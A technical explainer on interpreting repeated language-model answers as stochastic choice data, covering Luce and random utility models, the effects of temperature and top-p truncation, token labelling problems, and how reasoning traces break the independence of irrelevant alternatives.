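# Repeated Sampling of Language Models as Stochastic Choice Data

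## What does it mean to treat repeated model answers as choice data?

A large language model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice. People, too, do not always make the same choice when offered the same options again. Psychologists and economists have studied this variability in people since the 1920s under the name "stochastic choice". Researchers now apply the theory of stochastic choice to language models. They ask a model the same question many times, count the answers, and treat each answer's share of the total as the probability that the model chooses it.

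Suppose a researcher asks a model to pick one of three apartments for a tenant. Apartment A is small and close to the tenant's office, B is larger and half an hour away, and C is the cheapest and an hour away. The researcher asks 100 times, each time in a new conversation with no record of earlier answers. The model picks A 62 times, B 30 times and C 8 times.

The simplest inference an analyst might draw from these three numbers is a ranking of A over B over C. A bolder inference is how strongly the model prefers one apartment to another, since 62 against 30 looks like a moderate preference, while 98 against 2 would look like a firm one. The analyst would also like to predict which apartment the model will pick if A is no longer available. With enough apartments of varying rent and commute, the analyst should also be able to estimate how much extra rent the model accepts for ten minutes less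 on the train.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) took roughly this approach in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk, and estimated from the choices how strongly each model avoids risk. They care about these preferences because someone who hands a decision to a model cannot specify in advance what to do in every case, so the model's default determines whatever the instruction leaves open.

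The counts alone are not enough to support any of these inferences, though. A may have been chosen most often because it was listed first, or because the model is biased towards the letter A. When Buchanan and Foster asked GPT-4o to choose between pairs of identical portfolios, the model put nearly all its probability on one of the two letters.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Before each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means the token is a more likely continuation of the text so far. Logits can be negative and need not sum to 1, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. A sampling program then draws one token at random according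 to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

If the researcher tells the model to reply with a single letter, one random draw determines which apartment it chooses. If the model writes a paragraph of reasoning first, it samples every token of that paragraph at random, and the final letter depends on the reasoning it sampled.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. A gap of about 0.7 makes one token twice as likely as another. The sampling program divides all scores by the temperature before it applies softmax, so a temperature below 1 widens the gaps and one above 1 narrows them. In the apartment example, if the model answered with single letters at temperature 1 and the counts match its probabilities exactly, the same scores would give counts of about 80, 19 and 1 at temperature 0.5, and about 49, 34 and 17 at temperature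 2. Close to zero, the model would pick A practically every time. Changing the temperature therefore changes how strong the model's preferences appear, but not how it ranks the options.

Many systems also drop unlikely tokens. Under top-p truncation, the sampling program sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p, and discards the rest. With p at 0.9, the program keeps apartments A and B, which together hold 92 percent of the probability, and discards C. The researcher would then count about 67, 33 and 0, and might report that the model never takes the cheap apartment, when the top-p setting had removed it. Buchanan and Foster therefore set top-p to 1, which keeps the whole vocabulary, and also fixed the temperature at 1. The entire procedure that picks tokens from the model's probabilities, including temperature and any cut-off,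 is usually called decoding.

Repeated sampling is sometimes an indirect way to get information that could be read from a model's internals. Seven of the twelve models had open weights, meaning that anyone can download and inspect them, so Buchanan and Foster ran each question once and read the logit scores of the answer letters directly. The other five came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the internals closed. For those, the researchers mostly had to ask each question many times and count the answers, as one does with people.

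### Menus, frequencies and the trouble with a single menu

The set of options in one question is a menu. A choice frequency is the share of repeated answers that pick a given option from a given menu, here 0.62 for apartment A. It is an estimate of an underlying probability, and another hundred runs might well give 0.57 or 0.66. The theory is about the stochastic choice function, which assigns these underlying probabilities to the options in every menu.

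*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) calls the same object a random choice rule and reads its probabilities as frequencies. The odds of A against B are then the number of times the chooser picks A divided by the number of times they pick B. This reading arguably fits a language model better than it fits a person, because a model in a fresh context has no earlier answers to remember. Someone who has to choose among the same three apartments a hundred times will remember their earlier answers and start to repeat them, or to vary them out of boredom.

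The definition applies to every menu, but the hundred answers cover only the one with all three apartments. Three apartments also make three pairs, for a total of four menus with at least two options. Ten apartments would make 1,013 menus of that kind.

A single menu cannot separate one theory of choice from another, because nearly any theory can reproduce three shares. A, B and C may appeal to the model in the proportion 62 to 30 to 8. The model's ranking of the apartments may instead vary from run to run, with A on top 62 percent of the time. Or the model may take the first apartment that seems good enough, and A usually comes up first. All three explanations fit the data, and the researcher can tell them apart only by changing the menu, say by removing C, and asking again. The data therefore have to include overlapping menus, in which the same options appear with different alternatives.

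### Three families of models

The proposal about pull is the Luce model, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Each option has a fixed positive weight, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the menu's total weight. Only the ratios between weights matter, so weights of 31, 15 and 4 give the same probabilities as 62, 30 and 8. If C is removed from the menu, the model predicts A in 62 cases out of 92, or about 67 percent.

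Luce started from a condition on choice in stages rather than from weights: the probability of choosing A from the full menu equals the probability that the choice falls in a smaller group containing A, times the probability of choosing A from that group alone. For the apartments, 0.92 times 0.674 is 0.62. In Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' restatement of his theorem, the condition holds exactly when suitable weights exist, provided that each option has some chance of being chosen over each other option when only those two are offered. The condition also amounts to the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two options do not change when other options are added or removed.

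IIA is a strong assumption. If the landlord of A adds an identical apartment one floor up, the copy should get the same weight as A. The Luce model then gives each of them about 38 percent, and B falls from 30 percent to about 19. That seems wrong, because a tenant who was going to take B has no reason to switch to a copy of A. One would expect A and its copy to split A's original 62 percent. Whether language models satisfy IIA has to be measured. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two, the odds between the original two changed for all twelve models.

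Random utility models handle the twins better. In these models, the chooser draws a ranking at random from a distribution that is the same for all menus, then picks the option on the menu that ranks highest. The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 described comparisons between two things as comparisons between fluctuating impressions of them. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak generalised it in 1960. An option's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all rankings that place it highest on the menu (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024, *Simon's bounded rationality*). The Luce model is a special case that adds a particular kind of random noise to fixed utilities.

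Random utility doesn't require IIA, but it still implies regularity, which means that adding an option never raises the probability of an option already on the menu. This holds because an apartment ranked first of three is still first after one of the others is removed. If C is removed again, apartment A must keep its 62 percent and can gain at most the 8 percent that went to C, so its new share must lie between 62 and 70 percent. A measured share of 67 percent would be consistent with both Luce's model and random utility. A share of 63 percent, with enough samples, would count against Luce's model only, and a share of 50 percent would count against both.

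Giarlotta and Petralia cite a result by de Clippel and Rozen that, as the number of options grows, the fraction of possible stochastic choice functions that random utility can explain shrinks towards zero. Passing a test of random utility is therefore informative when there are many options. Giarlotta and Petralia also cite a large online experiment by Aguiar and colleagues, which suggested that random utility does not explain how the participants chose as a population. The data did not rule out models in which people notice only some of the options. So if a language model fails the test, people may fail it too.

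The economist Daniel McFadden made random utility a working statistical tool. He recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to find a practical way to put the idea into empirical models. The first of these are called multinomial logit models, and they use Luce's formula. McFadden reasoned about a population whose tastes vary, in which a change in cost leads some people to switch alternatives.

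Random satisficing drops the assumption that the chooser compares all the options. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that there was no evidence that people facing complicated choices carry out the calculations of classical theory. He described a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable and has to answer each offer before seeing the next. The seller accepts an offer of $16,000 on Monday, even if $25,000 would have come on Tuesday. Simon called the threshold an aspiration level, and later writers call the behaviour satisficing.

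That rule is not random by itself, but Simon noted that an observer may not know the order in which a chooser examines the options. Random satisficing treats this order as random, and the chooser takes the first option that reaches the threshold. The counts therefore may not reflect strength of preference. If all three apartments are good enough, the 62 picks measure how often A comes up first and give no information about whether A is better than B.

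In Simon's account, the aspiration level also rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A language model carries no search history from one fresh context to the next, so at least that source of change is absent. But Giarlotta and Petralia point out that the meaning of "satisficing" depends so heavily on context that its testable consequences may be unclear. A researcher has to specify the threshold and how the search order arises before any data can count against the satisficing model.

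### Whose randomness, and how many choosers?

When we fit stochastic choice models to a language model's answers, we have to decide whose randomness the frequencies reflect. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues model a decision maker under time pressure, who sees the options noisily and makes fewer mistakes when given more time, so the noise belongs to the decision maker. In a language model, part of the randomness comes from a sampling program that draws each answer at a temperature somebody set. Lowering the temperature can raise an option's count from 62 picks to 80 without changing the network. Buchanan and Foster accordingly treat the logit scores as the model's utilities and the effect of temperature as decoding noise. One could reply that nobody ever gets an answer from the scores alone, so the chooser is the network together with its sampler, and the finding is in the frequencies rather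 than the scores.

The other question is how many choosers there are. Thurstone's fluctuating impressions can belong to a single judge who wavers, while McFadden's distribution of tastes describes many people, each of whom may be perfectly consistent. The mathematics is the same in both cases. With human data, researchers usually know which case applies because they know how many people took part. With a language model it is unclear, because the model learned from text by a vast number of writers and can answer as any of many personas, whether it adopts them itself or a user assigns them. Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents rely on this. The 62 picks of apartment A may come from one chooser who leans towards short commutes, or from a crowd of personas, 62 percent of whom would always pick A. With one answer per fresh context, both would produce the same counts.

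## When the answer is a single token, is the choice rule already Luce's model?

Within a single prompt, the choice rule is already Luce's model if the language model answers with one letter and the sampling program discards no tokens. Softmax gives the letters' probabilities exactly the form Luce proposed, whatever the question was and however the network arrived at its scores. A researcher who fits the Luce model to a hundred answers from one menu will therefore get a perfect fit and learn nothing about preferences from it. To learn about preferences, the researcher has to compare prompts, which requires an assumption about how the scores in one prompt relate to the scores in another.

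### Softmax in Luce's terms

Write uᵢ for the logit score of token i and T for the temperature. The probability of drawing token i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. This is Luce's formula with the weight exp(uᵢ/T), which is positive for any score. The shared word "logit" can confuse readers at this point. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes, discrete choice theory calls the softmax form "multinomial logit", while machine-learning researchers use "logits" for the raw scores that go into it.

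Suppose the letters A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, and every other token scores so low that we can ignore it. At temperature 1, exponentiating the scores gives weights of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. At temperature 0.5, the program doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0 before exponentiating, and the probabilities become 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent.

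The odds between two tokens are exp((uᵢ − uⱼ)/T), so they depend only on the temperature and the gap between the two tokens' scores. Halving the temperature squares the odds. When it falls from 1 to 0.5, the odds of A over B rise from 2.7:1 to 7.4:1, and the odds of A over C rise from 7.4:1 to about 55:1.

### The same probabilities as noisy utilities

Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is also a random utility model. Each token gets a utility made of its score plus noise, and the token with the highest utility wins:

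Uᵢ = uᵢ + T·gᵢ

The gᵢ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve in which a draw falls below z with probability exp(−exp(−z)). Its standard deviation is about 1.28, so at temperature 1 the noise overturns a one-point lead fairly often. At temperature 0.5 the noise is half as wide.

To derive softmax from Gumbel noise, we first find the probability that token i wins when gᵢ is fixed. Token i wins if its utility exceeds that of each rival j, which means gⱼ < gᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/T. If we write t for exp(−gᵢ), the Gumbel formula gives the probability of beating one rival as exp(−t·exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/T)). The draws are independent, so we multiply these probabilities over all rivals by adding the exponents.

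The last step is to average over gᵢ. If gᵢ follows a Gumbel distribution, t follows an exponential distribution with density exp(−t). This density has the same form as the factor for a rival with score uᵢ, so it supplies the missing term for token i in the sum. The average is then the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, where K is the sum of exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/T) over all tokens, including i. The integral equals 1/K, and multiplying the numerator and denominator by exp(uᵢ/T) gives the softmax formula. For token A in the example, K is 1 + 0.368 + 0.135, or 1.503, and 1/1.503 is 66.5 percent.

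The result depends on the shape of the noise and on when the program draws it. With normally distributed noise, adding a third option would slightly shift the odds between the first two, so the Luce form would hold only approximately. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), which states the same result in a corollary titled "The noise scale is the temperature", contrasts drawing fresh noise at every token with drawing it once and keeping it throughout decoding and across inputs. Only fresh noise reproduces temperature sampling. Fixed noise would act more like a taste, since it would push the answers to different questions in the same direction.

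The equivalence doesn't show that the network computes utilities and then adds noise to them. The program can draw directly from the softmax probabilities without any Gumbel noise, and the counts would look the same. To infer people's utilities, McFadden's method has to assume a distribution for the noise. With a language model, the sampling program fixes that distribution, and researchers can read the scores directly if the model is open-weight. Whether those scores should be called "utilities" depends on how they behave when the prompt changes.

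### Removing an option from the draw and from the prompt

If a researcher asks a model to name A, B or C at random, without describing any apartments, the answers will fit the Luce model as well as answers about rent and commuting do, because any positive shares can serve as weights. Some other signs of rationality also appear regardless of the question. Buchanan and Foster point out that rankings within one prompt are transitive by construction (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), because each token's score is a single number.

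Independence of irrelevant alternatives follows from the formula if "removing C" means forbidding the sampling program to draw the letter C, because the odds of A against B don't involve C's score. With scores of 2 and 1, A then gets 73.1 percent and B 26.9 percent, and the odds are still 2.7 to 1. But the description of apartment C is still in the prompt. To take C off the menu, the researcher has to delete it from the prompt, and the network then computes all its scores afresh from a different text. Softmax allows the new scores for A and B to be 1.5 and 1.2, for example, which would give A only 57 percent.

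*Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. A model asked how important family is might put 84 percent on "very important" and 7 percent on "not very important" when the list also includes "not at all important". Deleting that last option, which had received hardly any probability, might change the figures to 75 and 15 percent. The odds of "very important" over "not very important" would then fall from 12:1 to 5:1. Numbers like these would also violate regularity, because putting the deleted option back raises "very important" from 75 to 84 percent. So the answers to each version of the question can fit Luce's model perfectly even when no random utility model fits both versions.

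This also matters outside research. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) describes commercial services that take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. Customers set thresholds on these probabilities and compare them across calls. Both practices assume that an option's probability depends on the text and the option, not on the other options listed.

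### From scores to preferences

To compare prompts, Buchanan and Foster assume that each score has the form

uᵢ = κVᵢ + ζ.

Vᵢ is the utility of option i. The number κ converts utility into logit units and has to be the same in every prompt. The shift ζ may differ between prompts, but it is the same for all tokens within one, so it drops out of every gap. For portfolios they use

Vᵢ = μᵢ − βRᵢ,

where μ is the expected return in percent and R is the squared standard deviation plus the squared return. The coefficient β measures risk aversion. At zero the model cares only about return, and a higher β means that it gives up more return to avoid risk.

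Suppose portfolio A has a 5 percent return and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and portfolio B has a 12 percent return and a standard deviation of 20 percent. R is 125 for A and 544 for B. With β at 0.005, the utilities are about 4.4 and 9.3. With κ at 0.4, B's score is about 2 points higher, so the model picks A about 12 percent of the time at temperature 1 and about 2 percent at temperature 0.5. These values of β and κ lie within the range that Buchanan and Foster estimated for their twelve models.

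Doubling κ changes every probability in the same way as halving the temperature T, so a researcher who sees only the sampled answers can estimate κ/T but not κ itself. This is an old problem in discrete choice. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, explains that data identify only the product of the scale and each coefficient, and that researchers usually set the scale to 1. With a language model, the researcher often knows the temperature and can multiply κ/T by T to get κ, but if the provider hides the temperature, κ stays unknown.

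The ratio of the coefficients avoids this problem. In the formula for the log-odds, the difference in return has the coefficient κ/T and the difference in R has −κβ/T. Dividing the second by the first cancels κ and T and leaves −β. A chooser with β = 0.005 is indifferent between portfolio A and a portfolio with a standard deviation of 20 percent and a return of about 6.6 percent, so it is equally likely to choose either one at any temperature.

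Willingness to pay is a ratio of the same kind. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a multinomial logit to a model's choices and uses the estimated coefficients to compute how much the model would pay for a feature. If a view added 0.6 to an option's log-odds and each extra dollar subtracted 0.02, the view would be worth 30 dollars. Halving the temperature would double both coefficients and leave the 30 dollars unchanged.

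Temperature can't separate preference from position bias, however. In Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model of a person choosing under time pressure, the exponent is u/λ + α, where u is utility, λ is noise and α is an initial bias. More time shrinks λ, which increases the role of utility but leaves the bias unchanged, so an analyst can tell the two apart by varying the deadline. A language model's bias towards the letter A is already in the score, so temperature divides it along with the utility. Lowering the temperature strengthens both, and raising it pushes the answers towards an even spread instead of exposing the bias. To separate the two, the researcher has to swap the letters assigned to the options.

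### Two ways to estimate the coefficients

For open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the scores of the two letters on each menu and run an ordinary linear regression:

u_A − u_B = α + θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR + error

Δμ and ΔR are the differences between the two portfolios, and α is the advantage of the letter A. Then κ is θ₁ and β is −θ₂/θ₁. They also present every menu a second time with the letters swapped. Suppose A leads by 1.5 points in the original and by 0.5 after the swap. Half the difference, 0.5, is due to the portfolio that was first called A, and the other 1.0 is due to the letter. The regression on these corrected gaps needs no α.

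Temperature does not appear in the regression because the program has not sampled anything yet. The same prompt gives the same scores every time, so any error comes from the quadratic formula not fitting the scores exactly, not from sampling noise.

How well the formula describes the corrected gaps depends on the menus. Buchanan and Foster chose 680 pairs that spread the differences in return and risk as widely and independently as possible, and the formula explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the gaps. On random pairs from the same pool, it explained 48 to 71 percent. For all seven open-weight models, the estimates of κ were 7 to 47 percent higher on the random pairs, while those of β changed by at most 12 percent. A constant κ therefore looks doubtful, possibly because the scores level off when the differences between portfolios become large. The ratio β is much more stable, which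 is somewhat reassuring because it describes the model's attitude to risk.

For closed models the data are counts. The probability of A on menu j is

pⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + γ₁Δμⱼ + γ₂ΔRⱼ))),

and Buchanan and Foster look for the coefficients that make the observed counts most likely. If the model chose A in Yⱼ of nⱼ valid answers, they maximise

Σⱼ [Yⱼ ln pⱼ + (nⱼ − Yⱼ) ln(1 − pⱼ)].

If A won 3 of 20 answers on a menu, coefficients that predict 12.3 percent for A add −8.5 to the sum, and coefficients that predict 30 percent add −9.7, so the first set fits this menu better. The computer searches for the coefficients with the highest total over all menus. Then β is −γ₂/γ₁, and κ is γ₁ times the temperature.

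Counts carry less information than scores. On a menu where the model always picks the same portfolio, the counts put a lower limit on the gap but can't show how large it is. If this happened on every menu, and some pair of slopes predicted all the choices, steeper slopes would always fit better. κ would then have no finite estimate, and β would be known only to lie within some interval.

A good fit across hundreds of menus is evidence about preferences, because at most three coefficients have to account for all the gaps. But it can't show whether irrelevant alternatives affect the odds, because all the estimation menus are pairs. Testing that requires adding a third option and checking whether the odds between the first two change, which Buchanan and Foster did separately.

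### What truncation does to the odds

The derivation requires every token to have a positive probability, because Gumbel noise has no upper limit and so any token can be chosen. Top-p truncation violates this requirement, and so does top-k, which keeps only the k most likely tokens.

The outcome also depends on the order of operations. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, report that HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang, three common programs for running open-weight models, apply temperature before truncation by default, while llama.cpp truncates first. If temperature comes first, it changes which tokens survive. For the three scores above, the percentages for A, B and C are:

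| Temperature | No truncation | Temperature, then top-p 0.9 | Top-p 0.9, then temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 91.8 / 7.5 / 0.6 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 92.4 / 7.6 / 0 |
| 1 | 66.5 / 24.5 / 9.0 | 73.1 / 26.9 / 0 | 73.1 / 26.9 / 0 |
| 2 | 50.6 / 30.7 / 18.6 | 50.6 / 30.7 / 18.6 | 62.2 / 37.8 / 0 |

At temperature 2, the same model with the same settings picks C almost one time in five under one program and never under the other. If the program truncates before applying temperature, temperature at least remains only a scale parameter among the remaining tokens.

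Economists have a model for choices of this kind. In the general Luce model of Echenique and Saito, which *Assortment and Price Optimization Under the Two-Stage Luce model* (2017) applies to retail, a first stage selects some options from a menu, Luce's rule divides the probability among them, and the rest get zero. This model does not guarantee regularity. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) has an example of two-stage choice in which adding a fourth option raises another option's probability from 33 to 50 percent.

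Top-p can do the same to a model whose scores satisfy IIA perfectly. Suppose A and B have weights of 91 and 9. With a threshold of 0.9, the program discards B, and the model picks A every time. Suppose an option C with a weight of 5 is then added, and the other weights stay the same. A's share of the total drops to 86.7 percent, which is below the threshold, so the program keeps B. A and B together have 95 percent, so it discards C. The model now picks A 91 percent of the time and B 9 percent, so adding C, which is never picked, has raised B's share from 0 to 9 percent. A researcher who didn't know about the top-p setting would conclude that the model violates random utility, when the violation comes entirely from the sampling program.

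### Tokens and labels that don't match

Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, including tokens that aren't on the menu. Buchanan and Foster call the combined probability of the menu's letters the completeness index. It was close to 1 for most of their models, but Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability outside the menu. A higher temperature increases that share. If 1,000 other tokens each have a score of −8 and the letters have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the other tokens hold 3 percent of the probability at temperature 1 and 77 percent at temperature 2. Top-p does little to prevent this at high temperatures if temperature is applied first. Roush and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens per step at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2.

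Dropping the invalid answers and rescaling the rest leaves the odds between the letters unchanged, for the same reason that forbidding the letter C does. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses this rescaled probability in its main results. But a dropped answer may still contain a choice. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "I believe the answer is A". Its first token is "I", and if the model phrases its choices of A this way more often than its choices of B, dropping these replies biases the odds. The opposite error occurs when a reply that begins "A shorter commute matters most" is counted as a choice of apartment A, although "A" is only an article there. The paper's remedy, output prefilling, is to write the beginning of the model's reply for it. Buchanan and Foster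 put the words "I choose Option" at the start of the reply for open-weight models and at the end of the prompt for closed ones.

One letter can also correspond to several tokens. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35, while "D" with a space in front is token 423. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two tokens on multiple-choice tests with 15 models. The choice of token changed measured accuracy by up to 11 percent and changed which model ranked first. Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of all tokens that spell the letter, including lower-case versions, so they don't have to pick one. In Llama 3.1, this sum covers seven tokens for A and eight for B.

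Adding up the probabilities of tokens that spell the same answer preserves the Luce form at any one temperature, because the weights add. But temperature then no longer just rescales the log-odds between answers. If two tokens spell A, one token spells B, and all three have the same score, the odds of A over B are 2 to 1. Halving the temperature leaves them at 2 to 1 because the three scores are equal, whereas doubling the log-odds would square the odds to 4 to 1.

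The same thing happens when an answer consists of several tokens. Suppose the apartments are called Oak Street, Oak Lane and Elm Street. The program first draws "Oak" or "Elm" and then the second word, so the probability of a name is the product of two softmax probabilities. If the scores tie wherever there is a choice, Elm Street gets 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each, at every temperature. Elm Street leads because the other two names share a first word, but an analyst who treated each name as one token would mistake that lead for a preference.

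## What changes when the model reasons before it answers?

If a model reasons before it names an apartment, the final letter still comes from a softmax draw, and Luce's formula still describes that draw. But the softmax scores now depend on the reasoning trace (the text the model writes before its answer), which differs from run to run. The frequencies a researcher counts therefore average over many Luce rules, one for each trace. This average can rank the options differently at different temperatures, and it generally violates IIA.

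### Answers as an average over traces

Write x for the prompt, z for a trace and a for an answer. The probability of an answer is then a sum over traces, as Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) write it in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*:

P(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(a | x, z).

P(z | x) is the probability that the model writes exactly the trace z, which is the product of the softmax probabilities of all its tokens. P(a | x, z) is the probability of the answer a once the trace is complete. The sum runs over every trace the model could write. There are too many to list, so researchers sample them. A hundred runs give a hundred traces with one answer each.

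Most of the randomness may come from which reasoning trace the program draws. Suppose the letter A has a probability of 98 percent after 62.5 percent of traces and 2 percent after the rest. Apartment A then gets 62 percent of the answers, even though its probability is close to 0 or 1 after every trace. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.236 in this example. Drawing the final letter contributes only 0.020 of that (0.98 times 0.02). The other 0.216, or 92 percent, comes from differences between traces.

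This makes the scores of open-weight models less convenient. Reading the letters' scores after a single trace would give 98 or 2 percent in this example, never 62. The researcher has to average over many traces, using probabilities rather than scores. If A's probability is 99 percent after one trace and 50 percent after another, the average is 74.5 percent, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 91 percent.

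Asking for the letter without any reasoning doesn't give the average either. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses separate symbols for the two probabilities for this reason, and they can differ widely. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had models play a game in which one of two actions could win eight times the base prize. At a base prize of 100 dollars, Qwen3.8 27B chose that action in 67 percent of its one-letter answers. With reasoning switched on, the same model chose it at least 95 percent of the time at every prize level. This fits Foster's wider finding that reasoning makes choices more deterministic.

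Evidence on how early a reasoning trace settles the answer comes mostly from maths and science questions, not from preferences. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) cut traces at selected points, let the model finish each one many times, and recorded how often each final answer came up. They looked for the point after which one answer keeps at least 80 percent of the probability. Among traces by the same model on the same task, the position of that point had a standard deviation of about a third of the trace's length, twice the variation between models. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), which uses a similar measure, reports that models sometimes settle on a wrong answer very early.

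*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) comes closer to splitting the variance, but it measures stated confidence rather than choices. For each question, the researchers sampled 16 complete traces. Separately, they fixed one solution and answer and sampled 16 analyses of it. Confidence varied somewhat with the solution and answer fixed, and noticeably more across the complete traces. I expect choices to behave similarly, but the researchers did not test this.

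### Temperature on tokens is not temperature on answers

Temperature changes how strong a preference looks but not the ranking when the model answers with a single letter, whereas it can reverse the ranking when the model writes a reasoning trace first. Suppose a model is choosing between apartments A and B, and the first token of its trace determines the rest of the trace and the answer. One opening token has a probability of 0.4 and leads to A, while six others have a probability of 0.1 each and lead to B. At temperature 1, the model chooses B 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5, it chooses A about 73% of the time, because lowering the temperature favors the most likely opening token.

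At temperature 0.5, the program squares each token's probability and rescales. Before rescaling, the opening that leads to A has a weight of 0.16, and the six that lead to B have 0.01 each, or 0.06 together. The model therefore answers A 73% of the time. Squaring the answer probabilities instead would have given A a weight of 0.16 and B 0.36, raising B's share from 60% to 69%.

The log-odds of A over B in this example are (ln 4)/T − ln 6. The first term compares a single opening that leads to A with a single opening that leads to B, and temperature scales it as usual. The second term comes from the number of openings that lead to B and doesn't depend on temperature. A is more likely than B below a temperature of about 0.77 and less likely above it.

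The layout of the trace matters too. Suppose the model first draws one of two opening tokens, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The likelier one then continues in six equally likely ways, all of which lead to B. There are still seven complete texts with the same probabilities as before, one at 0.4 and six at 0.1. But temperature 0.5 now compares 0.16 with 0.36 at the opening token, and B wins by 69 to 31. These are the shares of A and B in percent:

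| Layout of the trace | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5, token by token | Whole texts squared | Answers squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw among seven openings | 40 / 60 | 73 / 27 | 73 / 27 | 31 / 69 |
| Two openings, one with six continuations | 40 / 60 | 31 / 69 | 73 / 27 | 31 / 69 |

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) try to improve a model's reasoning without further training by sampling complete texts in proportion to their probability raised to a power α (squaring is the case α = 2). They prove that this differs from setting the temperature to 1/α, although they note that people often treat the two as the same. As Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Power-SMC*, the results differ because temperature rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 at every token, while the power rule rescales only once, over whole texts. Token-level temperature therefore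 compares openings by their total probability, even when that total is spread thinly over many continuations.

Later proofs say how large the gap can be. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give an exact formula for any two candidate tokens a and b:

(odds of a over b under the power rule) / (odds under temperature 1/α) = exp((α − 1)(H_b − H_a)).

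H is the Rényi entropy of order α, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the continuations after each token. It is zero for a single certain continuation and ln 6 for six equally likely ones. In the two-opening layout with α = 2, the formula gives a factor of 6, which matches the increase in the odds of A over B from 0.44 under temperature to 2.67 under the power rule.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), whose paper is also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that temperature and the power rule can produce almost entirely different outputs even when texts are only two tokens long. Suppose one opening is ten times as likely as the other but splits evenly over 10,000 continuations, while the rarer one has a single continuation. With α = 2, the rarer opening appears about 1 percent of the time under temperature and about 99 percent under the power rule. This case is constructed,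 and the gap is smaller in less extreme cases. In an example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), the less likely of two openings gets 31 percent under temperature 0.5 and 21 percent under the power rule.

The difference on real tasks is moderate. Azizi and colleagues compared the methods on MATH500, a set of competition problems, using Qwen2.5-7B and α = 4. Ordinary sampling solved 50 percent of the problems, sampling at temperature 0.25 solved 63 percent, and Karan and Du's approximate sampler for the power rule solved 71 percent.

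Neither procedure sharpens the distribution over the answers themselves. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, describe a case much like the seven openings, in which several moderately likely traces lead to the correct answer but the most likely trace leads to a wrong one. Raising each trace's probability to a power before summing the probabilities for each answer can make the wrong answer the most likely one. In their tests with a majority vote over eight samples, the power rule with α = 4 lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. They attribute part of the loss to this effect.

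An analyst who wants sharper answer probabilities can square the observed shares and rescale them. Arzhantsev and colleagues' formulas suggest interpreting the results as the answer shares among pairs of independent runs that agree. If single runs end in A 40 percent of the time and in B 60 percent, two runs both end in A 16 percent of the time and both end in B 36 percent of the time. Among the pairs that agree, B therefore leads by 69 to 31, however many traces lead to each answer. Choice theorists would probably find this the more natural notion of a less noisy chooser, but lowering the temperature doesn't generally produce it.

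### An average of Luce rules is not a Luce rule

Apart from the effect of temperature, averaging over traces also breaks IIA. Suppose half the traces end with weights of 8, 1 and 1 for apartments A, B and C, and the other half end with weights of 1, 1 and 8. Each trace follows Luce's rule exactly, and its weights are the same for every menu.

When only A and B are available, the model chooses A with probability 8/9 after one kind of trace and 1/2 after the other, for an average of 69.4 percent. B gets the other 30.6 percent, so the odds of A over B are 2.3 to 1. When all three apartments are available, A gets 80 percent after one kind of trace and 10 percent after the other, for an average of 45 percent, while B gets 10 percent after both. Adding C therefore nearly doubles the odds, to 4.5 to 1, although no single trace violates IIA. B loses a larger fraction of its share than A does because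 most of B's share came from traces that favour C, while most of A's came from traces after which the model rarely chooses C.

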